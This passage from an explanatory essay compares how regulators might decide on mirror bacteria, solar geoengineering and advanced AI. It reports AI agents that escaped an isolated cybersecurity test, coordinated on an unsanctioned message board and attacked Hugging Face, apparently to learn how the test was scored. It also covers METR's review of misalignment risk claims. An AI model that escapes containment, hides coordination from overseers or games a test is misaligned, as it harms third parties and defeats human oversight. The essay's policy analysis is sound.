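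*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. Detection would help authorities enforce a ban and might warn them of an escape. It would not help much after an escape unless someone could kill the bacteria faster than they spread.

A regulator is right to refuse here even if she thinks the warning is probably mistaken, because a ban sacrifices very little and she can lift it later. Governments and funders also have perhaps a decade to agree on a rule before any laboratory has a nearly finished organism to defend. The rule has to cover every country with the necessary skills, so an agreement is more urgent than the ten-to-thirty-year estimate suggests.

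### Advanced AI: a safety case that wears out

How AI might cause a catastrophe is less specific than a rebound in temperature or an infection that immune systems miss. A very capable system might pursue aims its developers didn't intend, which researchers call misalignment, and people might be unable to stop it. Someone could also use such a system to deliberately do enormous harm. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are based on judgement, and some senior people in the industry put it at 10% or more.

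METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR said its best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

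This gives a regulator some reassurance about the models METR considered, but much less about their successors. Unlike the Large Hadron Collider's three-layered safety case, METR's agreement rests mainly on one argument, which developers are steadily weakening by making models more capable. Each new model therefore needs a new argument, and a series of harmless models is little evidence about the first one that could do serious damage.

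### When the test escapes

Developers test their models in isolated computer environments before release, which corresponds to the contained stage of a staged permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

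An escape like this would have stopped the crop-pest insect at its first stage. The escape is direct evidence that testing a capable AI system can cause harm outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since the agents were apparently trying to do well on a test and people could investigate afterwards. The failure also provided a warning, which a mirror bacterium might not.

The warning makes liability more useful for AI than for mirror life. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could in principle award Weil's punitive damages in a case like this.

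### Who gives permission now

Developers still make most of the decisions themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

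These steps show that a leading company can slow down voluntarily, but also how little one company can achieve alone. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modelled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Research continues at Anthropic during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

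The European Union has the stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach, according to The Next Web (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could not regulate the experiment that made a model dangerous, though it could still keep the model off the market.

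American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law and in 2028 will become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

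None of these laws makes a developer prove that a model is safe before training it. In practice, the authorities have to find a reason to intervene, so they bear the burden of proof, which the Wingspread participants wanted to place on those proposing an activity. Reports and audits can supply such a reason, but incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

### Proceeding or prohibiting

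The first argument for proceeding with advanced AI is its benefits, since Jones's and Bostrom's models show that much longer lives could justify risks far above any limit a nuclear regulator would accept, at least if only people now alive count. Developers can add that METR thought the risk from one company's 2026 models was probably low, and that people discover problems like the July break-in only by building and testing the systems. A country that stopped alone would give up the benefits and still face the danger from systems built elsewhere.

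Supporters of prohibition can reply that most of these benefits would still be available after a delay. Medicine could also advance in other ways, including through narrower AI tools, while extinction would end medical progress altogether. They can also point out that developers cannot yet show that a much more capable system would be safe, and that nearly everyone exposed to the danger has had no say. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction, a hundredth of the industry's own 10% estimate, would mean eight million expected deaths.

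The two sides are partly talking about different systems. There is good evidence for proceeding with models that can't cause a catastrophe, and refusing them would deny people real benefits for little gain in safety. The evidence is poor for models that could cause one, since METR's main reason for reassurance no longer applies to them. A regulator could therefore let developers keep using existing kinds of model under inspection, but require permission before any training run that might produce a much more dangerous one. The developer would have to give a safety argument that doesn't depend on the model being weak, and show that its test environment can contain the model.

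This would be a conditional prohibition, since no developer can meet that standard today. It would work only if the other leading countries adopted a similar rule, and the regulator may have even less evidence about what they would do than about AI itself.

### Why the answers differ

The benefits lost by refusing explain more of the difference between the three cases than the probability of disaster does. That probability explains little because there is no reliable estimate of it for any of the three. A 1 in 10,000 risk is enough to rule out mirror bacteria because almost nobody would be worse off without them. The same risk would not by itself rule out aerosols that might prevent millions of deaths from heat, or AI that might cure common diseases.

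The three actions also differ in whether a small trial stays small. A few tenths of a degree of cooling fades if the spraying stops, so permission can be limited and temporary. A mirror bacterium reproduces, so even the smallest release could spread worldwide. AI falls somewhere in between, because people can switch off a model if it stays where they put it, which the agents in the July test did not do.

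New developments could change each decision. Cheap carbon removal would make a solar geoengineering programme easier to end, while signs of an approaching climate tipping point would make it more dangerous to refuse to start one. Strong evidence that ordinary immune systems can cope with mirror molecules would weaken the case for a ban, though the benefits would still have to justify the remaining risk. For AI, a reliable way to check a system's goals would most strengthen the case for proceeding, and an enforceable international agreement would most strengthen the case for prohibition.

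| Question | Solar geoengineering | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Sudden rebound in temperature, perhaps after another global disaster | Infections that spread through many species and that nobody can remove | Loss of control over a very capable system, or deliberate misuse |
| Quality of the probability estimate | Good climate models of the rebound; guesses about how likely a sudden stop is | Plausible mechanism; no probability | Expert judgements that differ widely; limited evidence from tests |
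| Cost of refusal | Possibly very high, because warming continues | Small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without living cells | Possibly very high, but partly recoverable after a delay |
| Scope for staged tests | Good below a few tenths of a degree, though effects are hard to detect | None with a living organism; some with separate molecules | Limited, because tests can leak and results may not hold for the next model |
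| Who could pay | Governments, for regional harm; nobody, for a severe termination shock | Nobody | Developers, for smaller incidents; nobody, for a catastrophe |
| Who decides in late 2026 | National governments, with no global agreement | Scientists and funders, while policy is still emerging | Mostly developers, under EU powers to intervene and state disclosure laws |
| Most defensible decision | Permit research; refuse large-scale use for now | Refuse | Permit weaker models under inspection; refuse much more capable ones until developers can show they are safe |
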